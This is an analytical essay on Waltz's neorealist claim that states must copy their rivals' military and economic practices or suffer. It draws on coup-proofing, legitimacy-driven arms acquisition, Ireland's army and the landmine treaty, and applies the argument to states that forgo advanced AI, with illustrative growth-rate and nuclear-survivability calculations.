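Talmadge applied the theory to North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. The two had a common history and fought each other, but the North built a much more effective army. A strong communist party controlled the North's officers. In the South, President Ngo Dinh Diem survived a coup attempt in 1960. He promoted loyal men, often bypassed his generals to give orders directly to local officials, and discouraged attacks that might cost many lives. The generals killed him in a second coup in 1963. Talmadge presents the comparison as an initial check rather than a full test, and the two armies also differed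 in their foreign support and in how they fought. But the comparison weakens explanations based only on outside threats, since both governments faced an obvious one.

Coup-proofing usually works for rulers, although it failed Diem. In a dissertation on the subject, Powell found that it prevents coups. It also makes leaders less willing to start disputes with other states, and it can leave the country more open to insurgency. A ruler who weakens his own army may therefore be acting rationally, because he keeps his job while his soldiers and the rest of the country suffer most of the harm from a lost war.

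A long war can lead rulers to strengthen armies they had weakened for fear of coups. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that coups become less likely during prolonged conflicts between states. Officers who seize power mid-war have to fight the war themselves, and they can't easily move troops from the front to the capital. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had weakened his army to protect himself, and it performed poorly against Iran for years. After Iran captured the Fao peninsula and threatened the city of Basra in 1986, Saddam gave his generals more freedom and expanded and trained the Republican Guard, which led the recapture of Fao in 1988.

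This sequence of failure, danger and correction fits Waltz's theory. But Iraq took nearly six years of war to make the correction, and Talmadge writes that even pressing foreign threats may override fear of a coup only slowly and partially, or not at all. Waltz assumes that a state is a single actor that aims to survive, and that assumption fails when the army that would protect the ruler from a coup differs from the one the state needs to defend itself.

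### Whether shelter makes the theory untestable

Realists can answer many of these cases by pointing out that Waltz limited his claim to states heavily involved in competition, so a sheltered state that holds back is doing what he expected. This is a fair reply for Tokugawa Japan. An observer in 1700 who knew nothing about its army could still have seen that the country was hard to reach and that nobody was trying to conquer it.

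In Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995), *History vs. Neo-realism*, two other realists, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, accept that Schroeder's evidence is a problem for Waltz, because it shows that states balance less often than he expected. But they think neorealism as a whole survives, because states that hid, joined the stronger side or specialized were still responding to outside dangers and trying to protect themselves. Schroeder compared the theory to "the night in which all cows are black," replying that the Elmans had claimed every reasonable position for neorealism and left nothing outside it.

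Schroeder's complaint is mostly right, but the Elmans said what would count against their argument. A critic would have to show that states, taken together, respond more to domestic pressures than to foreign ones, or that they choose policies that leave them less secure than the alternatives would. Talmadge's work provides some evidence of both. But the Elmans suggest that realists could widen the idea of a threat to include a leader's domestic rivals. The theory would then fit Diem's weak army as well as North Vietnam's strong one, and it is hard to think of an army that would count against it.

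Waltz also made his theory harder to test by arguing in 2000 that it would not be refuted even if states joined the stronger side more often than they balanced against it. He called the opposite view a "numerical fallacy" because states try many strategies and the theory predicts only a strong tendency to balance "when they have to." But a tendency is a claim about how often something happens, so counting is the right way to check it. In the same article, he cites a book that describes many states that neglected their security and were invaded or dismembered. These cases cannot show that neglect was the cause unless someone also counts the states that neglected their security and came to no harm.

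The claim becomes testable if researchers judge exposure, substitutes and the risk of a coup before they look at whether a state copied. Fazal's maps of rivalries provide a measure of exposure, treaties record which allies have promised to fight, and Talmadge's indicators cover the danger at home. Judged roughly in this way, the cases of holding back look like this:

| State and period | Exposure | Main substitute | Did holding back fit the theory? | Loss |
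|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1650–1800 | Low | Distance | Yes | Almost none until 1853 |
| China, 1842–1860 | High | Size, concessions | No | Land, money, control of trade |
| Germany and Japan since 1993 | Moderate to high | American guarantee | Yes, though Waltz predicted otherwise | No territory; dependence on an ally |
| South Africa since 1989 | Low | None needed | Yes | None |
| Ukraine, 1994–2014 | High | Written assurances | No | Crimea, then a full invasion |

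Five hand-picked cases can't show how often states that hold back are punished, and knowing how each case ended makes it hard to judge fairly how exposed the state was. Still, the two states that were exposed and poorly protected held back, which counts against the theory's claim that exposed states copy their rivals. Both suffered greatly, which supports its claim that such states suffer if they don't copy.

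Germany, Japan and South Korea could later provide a better test. According to Waltz, Japanese officials had indicated that their country would acquire nuclear weapons if it no longer trusted American protection. Realists could no longer attribute the three countries' restraint to that protection if it ended, their neighbors remained as dangerous as they are now, and all three still chose not to build the weapons.

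## Evidence that states copy for legitimacy rather than security

Many countries with no serious enemy still have fighter jets, military academies and a general staff. Neorealists usually attribute this similarity to competition. Constructivists and many sociologists think governments often copy one another to look like proper states, both to foreigners and to their own citizens. If they are right, similarity among states is not evidence that states suffer for being different.

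### Wendt's case against selection

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt accepts that natural selection once shaped political life. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BCE, compared with about 200 today, an average net loss of about 0.27% a year. Without shared rules to restrain them, aggressive groups could destroy or absorb peaceful ones, and Wendt thinks this helps explain how hostility became normal among states.

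But selection works this way only when survival is difficult, and Wendt argues that survival has become easy. Weak states survive next to strong ones, and Germany and Japan recovered from total defeat in 1945. He attributes much of this to sovereignty, under which states recognize one another's right to exist and so limit their own aggression. He concludes that natural selection helps only marginally to explain what states are like now. Wendt dates the change to 1648, which is too early, since nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since died. His argument is much stronger for the years since 1945.

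Wendt proposes cultural selection in place of natural selection, with ideas and practices spreading through imitation and social learning. Imitation can change a whole population of states within a generation, without any state being eliminated. But a government that wants to imitate successful states needs to know what counts as success. Wendt distinguishes material success, meaning power or wealth, from status, and argues that people's standards for both depend on their culture, whereas Waltz wrote as if everyone could see which states were succeeding. Medieval Europeans, for example, often admired a devout life more than a rich one. Conquering neighbors once brought rulers glory but now makes them outcasts.

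Social learning goes further, because it can change what a government wants. Wendt imagines two parties meeting for the first time. One acts on its guess about the other, and the other interprets the action, adjusts its own view and responds. A party that others repeatedly treat as an enemy will come to see itself as one. The stronger side has more influence over which view prevails, and Wendt quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch's description of power as "the ability to afford not to learn." If both sides start out thinking like realists, they will teach each other to behave that way.

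Wendt's argument rules out selection through state death, at least for recent decades, but it doesn't rule out fear as a reason to copy. He describes states that watch ruthless neighbors destroy peaceful ones and then become ruthless to avoid the same fate, which is almost identical to Waltz's account of emulation. States can also lose territory or influence without dying, so they have a reason to copy even when their survival is secure. To tell whether states copy out of fear or for standing, researchers need to know what governments copy and under what conditions.

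### What Waltz meant by socialization

Waltz's theory has its own social side, which makes the comparison harder. Wendt finds Waltz's idea of socialization thin because, in Waltz's account, rewards and punishments change how states behave but never what they want. Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, traces Waltz's approach to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a society has characteristics beyond those of its members. Ruggie also explains that Waltz considered states alike in the tasks they attempt. Self-help pushes them all to attempt tasks such as defending themselves, although some are much better at these than others. States that are alike in this sense can still have very different armies.

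Stacie Goddard and Daniel Nexon, in *Paradigm Lost?* (2005), argue that readers have paid too much attention to Waltz's market analogy and too little to his debt to structural functionalism. This school of sociology, influential in the 1950s and 1960s, explained social practices by how they help to keep a system going. On this reading, socialization and competition keep an anarchic system going. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, scholars still use terms from the old debates about functionalism without knowing where they came from.

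Cameron Thies tries to supply the mechanism that Waltz left out. In *State Socialization and Structural Realism* (2010) and a later book, he draws on role theory, a branch of social psychology. Established states encourage a new state to take up some roles, such as ally or regional power, and discourage it from others. Thies also applies this approach to rising powers such as China, considering material power as well as roles. A weak state may call itself a great power, but other governments are unlikely to treat it as one.

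If Thies is right, evidence that states follow social expectations does not by itself refute Waltz. The Bolsheviks adopted traditional diplomacy because they needed other governments to deal with them, and German princes excluded the Hanseatic League from the talks at Westphalia because it was not organized as they were. Both had something to lose by not conforming. Neorealists have more trouble explaining why a government would copy others when it would lose little by refusing, or copy something that makes it less safe.

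### Isomorphism

Sociologists had noticed a similar pattern among hospitals, schools and companies. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike, a process they called isomorphism. Competition can produce it by eliminating inefficient organizations, but they were more interested in three other causes:

- Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and other organizations that a body depends on.
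- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy organizations that seem successful.
- Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods in the same schools and take them from job to job.

Neorealists can accept much of this. Alchian also expected uncertain firms to imitate successful ones, and a weak state that adopts its protector's methods is responding to power. DiMaggio and Powell's most distinctive claim is that a practice can keep spreading after it has stopped improving anyone's performance, because people have come to expect it.

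If a practice spreads first because it is useful and later because people expect it, need should predict who adopts early but not who adopts late. Eyre and Suchman (1996), in *Status, Norms, and the Proliferation of Conventional Weapons*, cite a study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker that found this pattern in American cities between 1880 and 1935. The study looked at cities that reformed their civil service without their state government requiring it. A city's characteristics predicted whether it adopted the reform early, but they no longer predicted adoption once the reform had become standard. Neorealists and sociologists could therefore both be right about the same practice at different times.

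John Meyer and three colleagues applied this thinking to whole countries in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They imagined explorers discovering an unknown society on a remote island. They predicted that it would soon have schools, official statistics, a constitution and a government with the usual ministries. Experts and international organizations would arrive with a ready-made model of what a country should have. Meyer and his colleagues also expected a gap between form and practice, which they called decoupling. For example, a poor country can pass a compulsory schooling law long before it has enough teachers.

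There is evidence outside military affairs that states copy for legitimacy. Eyre and Suchman describe a study of national welfare programs by George Thomas and Pat Lauderdale, who found that a country's ties to the rest of the world predicted its programs, while measures of need, such as the share of old people, did not. But a neorealist can accept that states copy schools and pensions for legitimacy, since few governments think low pensions make them more likely to be invaded. Aid donors and lenders also encouraged many of these reforms, so governments may have wanted money more than legitimacy.

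### Fighter jets in new states

Armies are a better test, because the neorealist argument should be strongest there. Sylvanus Olympio, the first president of Togo, said that "we cannot be an independent nation without an army of some sort." He wanted only a small one, and in 1963 former soldiers whom he had refused to take into the army overthrew and killed him.

Eyre and Suchman argue that new states acquire modern weapons for some of the same reasons that they acquire flags. They note that many poorer countries kept a single squadron of four or five advanced aircraft, enough for an air show but seldom enough to affect a war. The F-20, an American fighter, was designed to be cheap, reliable and suitable for such countries, but the US Air Force didn't fly it and nobody bought it. Eyre and Suchman attribute this to its lack of prestige, but buyers also had practical reasons to prefer an aircraft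 that the US Air Force would keep supplying with parts and improvements for decades.

To test their argument, Eyre and Suchman counted the weapons of countries that had become independent between 1957 and the mid-1980s, leaving out those with fewer than about 750,000 people. They judged supersonic jets to be highly symbolic, and propeller aircraft and armored personnel carriers much less so. They measured each country's connection to world culture by the number of international governmental organizations it had joined. To measure the danger each country faced, they used its number of neighbors and the share of its independent history spent at war.

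A realist would expect the countries in most danger to have the most weapons, and membership in a postal union to make no difference. Eyre and Suchman expected danger to explain how many ordinary weapons a country had, and connection to world culture to explain how many jets it had. They found no pattern in 1970, when most of these countries were very young and had few weapons, but the results for 1980 and 1990 were clearer.

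| Characteristic of the country | Supersonic jets | Armored personnel carriers | Propeller aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share of years at war | More in both years | More in both years | More in both years |
| More organizations joined | More in both years | More in both years | More in 1990 only |
| Soviet ally | More in both years | More in both years | Fewer in 1980 |
| Higher income per person | More in 1990 only | More in 1990 only | No clear difference |

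War experience usually had the strongest effect, as a realist would expect. Countries under military rule did not have noticeably more weapons than those under civilian rule, and the number of neighbors made no clear difference. In 1980, Soviet allies had about 12 more supersonic jets and 100 more armored carriers than other countries, so the superpowers' choices mattered too.

The main evidence for the legitimacy argument is the link with membership in international organizations, which Eyre and Suchman also found across 138 countries worldwide. But the predicted contrast between types of weapon, which would have best separated the two explanations, mostly did not appear. Countries that belonged to more organizations had more armored carriers as well as more jets. Eyre and Suchman suggest that any modern military equipment may be symbolic for a new state. That is possible, but accepting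 it means dropping the prediction that made the theory easy to test.

A simpler explanation is population, which Eyre and Suchman did not control for, although they did control for income per person. A larger country will usually have more aircraft and trucks, and it will also join more organizations. Nigeria, for example, had about forty times as many people as the Republic of the Congo in 1980. Eyre and Suchman recognized that important countries may do more of both, and they reduced this problem by leaving out the smallest states and, in their main analysis, the rich industrial ones, but the remaining states still differed greatly in size.

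Eyre (1997), in *The very model of the major modern military*, concludes that weapons spread through the same processes as welfare systems and science policy boards. Eyre's results with Suchman support the more modest conclusion that danger matters a lot and legitimacy may matter too. More recent work has not settled the question. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems*, start from the observation that states regularly import major weapons they don't need for their security. *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip?*, an article in *International Security*, likewise notes that many arms transfers do not fit balance-of-power logic.

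### Ireland's conventional army

A case study of one country can provide better evidence of motives than a count of weapons. Theo Farrell studied Ireland, whose guerrillas had fought Britain to a truce in 1921 by ambushing soldiers and police and then disappearing among civilians. Britain remained by far the most likely invader, but the new Irish state built a small, conventional professional army with uniforms, barracks and British-style regiments, and in 1926 it sent officers to study at American military schools.

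Farrell argued in *Transnational Norms and Military Development* (2001) that Irish officers had absorbed an international idea of what a real army looks like. The title of an earlier article of his called their approach "suicidal defence planning," because a small conventional force would have had little chance against the British. The Irish army also lacked the money for conventional war. Defense spending in the 1930s was about £1.5 million a year, of which only some 5% went on weapons and similar equipment, according to North Strand Bombing's *The Irish Army during the Emergency* (2010).

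A realist who expects states to do whatever protects them best would have predicted that Ireland would build a guerrilla force, since it had just shown that guerrilla war could work. Farrell's case is strong evidence against that view. But Waltz expected states to copy the most successful powers, and in the 1920s all of those had conventional armies. On his theory, Ireland's choice of a conventional army is a case of emulation, though a foolish one.

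Ireland's government also had its own reasons to want a conventional army. According to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, the state built the army in 1922 under pressure from a looming civil war, with steady supplies from Britain. The army's skill in conventional fighting, including landings from the sea, helped the government win. The defeated part of the IRA, which had rejected the treaty with Britain, was still a threat, so teaching thousands of young men to fight as guerrillas would have been risky. The government was also wary of its own soldiers, and North Strand Bombing says it cut the army after the civil war partly to curb the army's political influence.

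Not everyone in the army shared the conventional view either. The Irish Story's *The Irish Defence Forces in the 1930s* reports that the intelligence branch drew up tentative plans in 1934 that recommended guerrilla-style defense. The army still formed two conventional divisions during the Second World War. By then it had a better reason to, because Irish and British officers had secretly planned to fight together if Germany invaded, and regular units could hold ground until British troops arrived.

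Ireland is therefore a good example of professional ideas shaping an army, but an imperfect test of neorealism. Its mistake, if it was one, also did it little harm. Nobody invaded, and the British navy stood between Ireland and Germany whatever kind of army the Irish had.

### Copying prestigious powers

In *Billiard Balls or Snowflakes?* (2007), Benjamin Fordham and Victor Asal examined whether other states come to resemble the major powers in their institutions and practices, and whether a major power's prestige affects how much others copy it. They found that prestige does help the practices of major powers to spread. The title refers to two views of states: realists often compare them to billiard balls, which differ only in size, while many students of domestic politics treat each country as unique, like a snowflake.

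A realist would expect states to copy what makes a rival strong, above all in military matters, and to ignore the rest. Evidence that a country's prestige also leads others to copy its domestic institutions favors the legitimacy account. But prestige and power are hard to separate. Scholars often measure a country's prestige by how many foreign governments keep diplomats there, and governments send diplomats to countries that could harm or help them, so the measure may also reflect power. The best evidence would come from countries whose prestige is much greater or much less than their power, but few major powers fit that description.

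The spread of Prussian practice after 1871 is a small example of the difference between copying for legitimacy and copying for security. Waltz noted that Britain and the United States did not follow the Prussian military system, but both copied its spiked helmet. British infantry began wearing it in 1878, and the US Army gave it to its foot soldiers for dress uniform in 1881. The armies that felt safest thus copied the part of the system that looked impressive but had no effect on their ability to fight, and both countries waited until the early twentieth century to create a general staff.

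### Two realist replies

Realists can reply that states gain prestige by winning wars. Spiked helmets became fashionable because Prussia had beaten France, and South American armies likewise changed which foreign armies they copied after major wars. The book *Following the Leader* argues that alliances show a similar pattern, in which one form dominates each period between major wars and becomes the standard for legitimate and credible cooperation. If states admire those that win wars, legitimacy may be only the means by which the lessons of military competition spread.

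This is partly right, but governments that admire a winner can copy things that had nothing to do with its victory. If Sharman is correct that armies seldom know why they won, governments will often copy the wrong parts. They can also go on admiring a country after it has lost the advantage that impressed them. Competition would then explain which country others copy, but much less about what they copy or whether it helps them.

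The other reply is that copying for show stops when war is near. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina's aircraft carrier went to sea and its crew prepared to attack the British fleet, but it returned to port after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*. Eyre and Suchman cite the carrier's limited use in the war as a sign that it was worth more as a symbol than as a weapon. The Argentine navy had probably bought the ship partly for prestige, but once the fighting started its commanders judged it by what it could do and how easily they could lose it. Eyre and Suchman also found that countries with more experience of war had more weapons, which fits this reply. Ireland fits it less well, because its army kept to its conventional habits even when it feared invasion.

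Some scholars think such evidence cannot refute Waltz. Jackson, in *Analyticism*, argues that critics and followers alike have misread Waltz's book by trying to get exact predictions about particular states from it. This reading protects Waltz from the Irish case, but it also means that no single army can support the theory, including the Prussian-style ones Waltz cited. Legro and Moravcsik, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, warn of the opposite danger, arguing that realists have absorbed so many ideas from other theories that the name no longer means much. A realist who counts prestige as a form of power, and the wish for it as a security motive, can explain why any army adopted spiked helmets but no longer disagrees with Wendt.

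### Whether restraint can spread

The two accounts lead to different predictions about weapons that states could have but don't. If governments copy mainly for security, a vulnerable state will give up a useful weapon only if it has a substitute, such as an ally, and will want the weapon back when the substitute fails. If they copy mainly for legitimacy, restraint can spread in the same way as arms, because a weapon that once marked a state as modern can come to be seen as one that only outcasts own.

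*Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) argues that we can't explain why states so rarely use chemical and nuclear weapons without knowing how people came to regard them as different from other weapons. Nearly every state has now joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. A realist would reply that gas is not very useful against soldiers with masks, so most governments gave up little by joining. It is harder to argue that nuclear weapons aren't useful, but fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in using them.

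Legitimacy can also encourage arms races. *The Dynamics of Prestige Races* notes that the desire for prestige can lead states to acquire nuclear weapons, aircraft carriers and space programs. Restraint that depends on shared ideas lasts only as long as people accept those ideas. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticizes earlier scholars for treating the norm against nuclear use as a fixed structure and overlooking how people contest it. It argues that the future of restraint depends heavily on whether leaders hold back because of the costs, because a nuclear threat would not be credible, or because of a norm that others may challenge, especially as nuclear weapons become more precise.

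The treaty banning antipersonnel landmines gives some support to both forecasts. These mines are cheap and useful for slowing an invading army, but after a campaign by charities and middle-sized countries such as Canada, more than 160 states joined the ban. The United States, Russia and China did not, so the countries that joined were not copying the strongest powers. For more than two decades the ban spread much as Wendt or Meyer would expect. In 2025, after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, although its border is much shorter than Finland's.

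## What the argument predicts for a state that forgoes advanced AI

The countries that left the landmine treaty had to wait only six months before they could legally stockpile mines again. Forgoing advanced AI would be harder to reverse because AI isn't a single weapon. Horowitz's article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which changed war by changing almost everything that armies and economies did. A government that forgoes advanced AI, choosing not to build or use systems it could obtain, is making several decisions, and Waltz's argument has different implications for each.

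### From Waltz's claim to a prediction

Waltz did not think that every state must adopt every new technology. His argument predicts a loss for a state that forgoes one only if four conditions hold:

- The technology makes a rival stronger relative to that state.
- The rival can reach the state and might want to use its strength against it.
- The state has no adequate substitute, such as an ally's protection.
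- The gap lasts long enough for the rival to exploit it.

When all four hold, the state will probably lose influence first, because other governments adjust to a change in strength before anybody fights. For example, a neighbor might stop objecting to the stronger state's navy, or a supplier might offer that state better terms. War becomes more likely if the weaker state won't accept how far it has fallen behind. It is least likely to lose its independence, because conquerors have very rarely abolished a state since 1945.

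Waltz also expected states to copy practices that had visibly succeeded, as Prussia's general staff had by 1871. Advanced AI has not yet decided a war, so a government that holds back today is forgoing an unproven military method, but it risks a defeat that would show other states the method works.

The argument also doesn't require every government to give in. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, summarizes a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He argued that military and economic competition constrains outcomes on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. This is close to what remained of Waltz's position after his concessions, and it too leaves open how long a state can keep making such choices. Tokugawa Japan did so for about two centuries.

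### Three kinds of forgoing

Very few countries could build a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its time, so most governments can't choose whether to forgo building one. A state that could build one but doesn't can still buy access to foreign models. It then depends on a supplier whose government may delay access or cut it off in a crisis. An ally of that government can usually accept this risk, but an exposed great power can't safely do so, because the leading suppliers may be in the country it fears.

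Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from much the same premises as Waltz. They expect economic power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has, because AI agents that can do skilled work turn capital into labor. If they are right, a state could keep much of its economic strength without building frontier models, provided it had plenty of chips and someone gave it access to good models.

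Keeping AI out of the armed forces carries a more direct risk of defeat, and a government may not learn how large the risk is until a war begins. A great power with a disputed border could lose a province, while a sheltered ally might merely become less useful to its protector if its ships and aircraft could no longer keep up.

A remote small state is protected mainly by its distance from possible attackers. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit from an American warship because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The following year the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, and nobody attacked. Distance protects less against cyberattacks, which are the best reason for such a state to want AI for its defense.

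Forgoing AI in the economy might do little harm at first but the most harm in the end, because a state funds its army by taxing its economy. Its people could still grow richer, for instance by importing goods that AI had made cheaper. But the state would become weaker relative to its rivals, and relative strength is what matters in Waltz's theory. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that many countries keep practices that seem to make them less competitive, such as stricter limits on nuclear energy than on fossil fuels. Rich countries can sustain many such practices. Whether they could also forgo AI depends on how much faster it makes their rivals grow.

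The likely losses, if the other conditions hold, are these:

| | Exposed great power | Sheltered ally | Remote small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does not build frontier systems** | Influence; a war if a rival keeps a decisive system to itself | Some influence over its protector and suppliers | Almost nothing |
| **Does not use AI in its armed forces** | Influence, then territory or a limited war | Usefulness to its protector; a war only if protection fails | Very little, apart from damage by cyberattack |
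| **Does not use AI in its economy** | Its rank as a great power and, in time, its ability to deter attack | Income and influence | Income and some of its skilled workers |

The table leaves out independence because forgoing only one of the three would rarely end it. The danger of losing independence is greatest for an exposed state that forgoes all three, or for an ally that does so and then loses its protector.

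These predictions are specific enough to test. It would count strongly against Waltz if an exposed great power with no protector kept advanced AI out of its army and economy for fifteen years while its rivals used the technology heavily, yet lost no influence or territory. The same result for a small, remote state would hardly count against him.

### How long a state could wait

Suppose that two states start out equally strong. One adopts AI throughout its economy and armed forces, and the other forgoes it. If the adopter's relative strength grows at a continuous rate *d* a year, it will be *e*^(*dt*) times as strong as the other state after *t* years. If deterrence fails once the ratio reaches 3 to 1, the time left is

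*t* = ln 3 / *d*

This comes to about 37 years if *d* is 3% and 7 years if it is 16%. The threshold is only illustrative and loosely based on the old military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. It matters less than the growth rate. Even if deterrence held until the ratio reached 10 to 1, the state would have only 14 years in the fast case and 77 in the slow one.

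The starting point matters too:

| Rival's strength at the start | Years left at 3% | Years left at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the state's own | 60 | 11 |
| Equal | 37 | 7 |
| One and a half times | 23 | 4 |

Since *d* is the gap between two growth rates, if a state grows at 2%, its rival would have to grow at 5% in the slow case and 18% in the fast one. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%. If that took a century, Britain outgrew the rest of the world by about 2.9 percentage points a year, so the slow case resembles one of the most dramatic rises in history. The fast case has no precedent among large economies. China's growth peaked at about 14% in 2007 and then slowed.

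Copying also takes time, so a state has to begin well before the deadline. Germany matched Britain's dreadnoughts in three to five years. Argentina hired its German mission 14 years after Chile did, China's J-20 fighter took about 20 years to enter service, and Japan defeated China 27 years after the Meiji government took power. If adopting AI takes 20 years and the gap keeps widening until adoption is complete, a state with an equal rival could wait about 17 years to start in the slow case, but would have to start 13 years before its rival in the fast case. If adoption took only five years, the state could wait about two years in the fast case.

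At 3%, most past military copying would have been fast enough. A government could watch for a decade, see what worked for others and catch up. The claim that states must adopt AI immediately or face disaster holds only if the rate is much closer to 16%, or if there is a sudden military breakthrough that no steady rate can represent.

A state can delay falling behind militarily by spending a larger share of its income on defense. If doubling the share doubles its military strength, the delay is 23 years in the slow case but only four in the fast one. After ten years at 16%, the rival's economy would be about five times as large. If the rival spent 3% of its income on its armed forces, the state that had forgone AI would have to spend 15% to match it, roughly the share that American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was spending in the 1980s.

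The calculation wrongly treats strength as a single number. A country with five times the income of another isn't five times as good at crossing mountains or governing a hostile population.

### Stronger states, weaker citizens

Several writers on AI worry more about what people would lose if a state copied its rivals than about what the state would lose by not copying them. Assadi compares the problem to the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, supported larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. But early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably not have chosen it.

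*Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it argues that competition strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Because "what is effective becomes mandatory" under competition, a seemingly beneficial technology can make people worse off if it gives an advantage to unequal kinds of state.

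Kulveit and colleagues explain how AI could do this, drawing on Tilly's view that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. If AI systems did most of the work and staffed the police and the army, and taxes on their profits funded the government, rulers would need their citizens much less. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend somewhat less on their citizens. Governments would still have reason to adopt AI, since a country that relied on people for defense or economic development might fall behind one that gave more power to AI.

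A country could try to avoid this by forgoing some of AI's economic benefits. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries did so, the most powerful economies might be in the states where people had the least power. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but they overstate the punishment when they write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced." Firms that resist may well go bankrupt, but states that resist will mostly lose influence, if the past two centuries are a guide. A country might reasonably accept that to keep its elections meaningful. European history also gives some comfort, since England's Parliament grew stronger while the country fought a series of expensive wars. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that English governments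 still needed taxpayers and sailors. History can't settle the point, because no state has ever been able to do without its people.

AI could also change which rulers copy their rivals. Talmadge found that rulers who feared a coup often rejected effective military methods because their officers might turn those methods against them. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their owners succeed in controlling them, don't form independent power bases or defy orders out of conviction. Rulers who kept their armies weak for fear of a coup might therefore be among the quickest to automate them. Fear of their own generals would be a large part of their motive, though from outside they would seem to be copying foreign rivals.

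### Nuclear weapons

A state that can destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked may not need to match its enemy in anything else, in which case the 3 to 1 threshold would matter little. Assadi's example is North Korea, whose economy he puts at about a twentieth of South Korea's (other estimates are much lower). Its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the South's political influence.

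Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might create. With "subnuclear dominance," a state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. A nuclear power that forgoes advanced AI should be able to survive a rival's subnuclear dominance, though it might lose limited wars and much of its influence. Its independence would be in doubt only if a rival gained a strategic monopoly.

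They describe several ways AI might produce such a monopoly. It could pinpoint submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. It could also improve missile defenses enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

All of these would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one. There is still an 87% chance that at least one gets through. Even if the attacker's success rate were 99.9%, the chance would be 18%, and few leaders would risk losing a major city at those odds.

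This calculation is weak because it treats each warhead's survival as independent of the others'. A discovery that let a rival find one submarine would probably let it find the whole fleet. A state can protect itself by spreading its warheads across submarines, trucks and aircraft, so that one discovery does not expose them all. But if it has forgone the AI its rival is using, it may not know which discoveries are possible. Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect an exposed great power to keep its independence, but the protection they give could disappear with little warning.

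### Protectors and suppliers

When an ally has promised to fight for a state, the state's safety depends on the rival's strength relative to the whole alliance's. A state that forgoes advanced AI could therefore be safe for as long as an ally that uses AI keeps its promise to protect it, much as Germany and Japan have been safe without nuclear weapons of their own.

Governments may be growing less willing to rely on a protector. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) write in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that many people assumed after the Cold War that economic integration would restrain rivalry, whereas many now assume that deep interdependence makes a country vulnerable. If that view spreads, allies will copy more than their present danger seems to require, because they will be insuring themselves against their protectors as well as their enemies.

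A state that has forgone AI may also be able to reverse that decision easily. A trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run, whereas stolen designs were not enough for China to match an American stealth fighter. Developers release some models for anyone to download, and the best of these have lately trailed the best closed models by months rather than years.

If a state always stays *L* years behind its rival, the rival's lead stops growing and settles at

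ratio = *e*^(*dL*)

Even in the fast case, where *d* is 16%, a state one year behind faces a rival only 17% stronger. A state three years behind faces a rival 1.6 times as strong. At twenty years the rival is about 25 times as strong, so copying at the pace of the J-20 would be far too slow. The rival's advantage reaches 3 to 1 at a lag of about seven years, the same as the time left in the earlier calculation.

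This is the strongest reason to doubt that a state would suffer badly merely for not building its own frontier systems. But it depends on developers continuing to release good models for download, and they could stop at any time. The state also needs chips and electricity, which take longer to obtain than the models.

A state can have an AI model without using it well. Bolivia hired European military missions for decades without getting a good army, and Horowitz's work on military innovation suggests that reorganizing is often harder than paying for equipment. RAND's *A New Age of Nations* (2026) introduces a paper in which Michael Mazarr argues that success with AI depends as much on people, governance and opportunity as on the technology.

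If Mazarr is right, a government would have to copy its rivals' ability to use AI more than their ability to build it. A state that built the best models but couldn't retrain its workers or reform its ministries might fall behind one that bought its models abroad. A state could also take years longer to catch up in using AI than in obtaining it. A government that plans to wait should probably prepare its institutions in the meantime.

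### Agreements and sabotage

Rivals could also agree to hold back together. Assadi names three conditions under which people could choose their future instead of having competition decide it: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or defenses so strong that each state can ignore what the others do. Tokugawa Japan had small versions of the first and third, since one family controlled the country and the sea kept most outsiders away.

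Someone who gives each condition a 30% chance, assuming the previous ones have not appeared, should put the chance that none appears at 34%. If competition would certainly decide the future in that case, that person should put the risk at 34% or higher. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers. He argues that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will appear.

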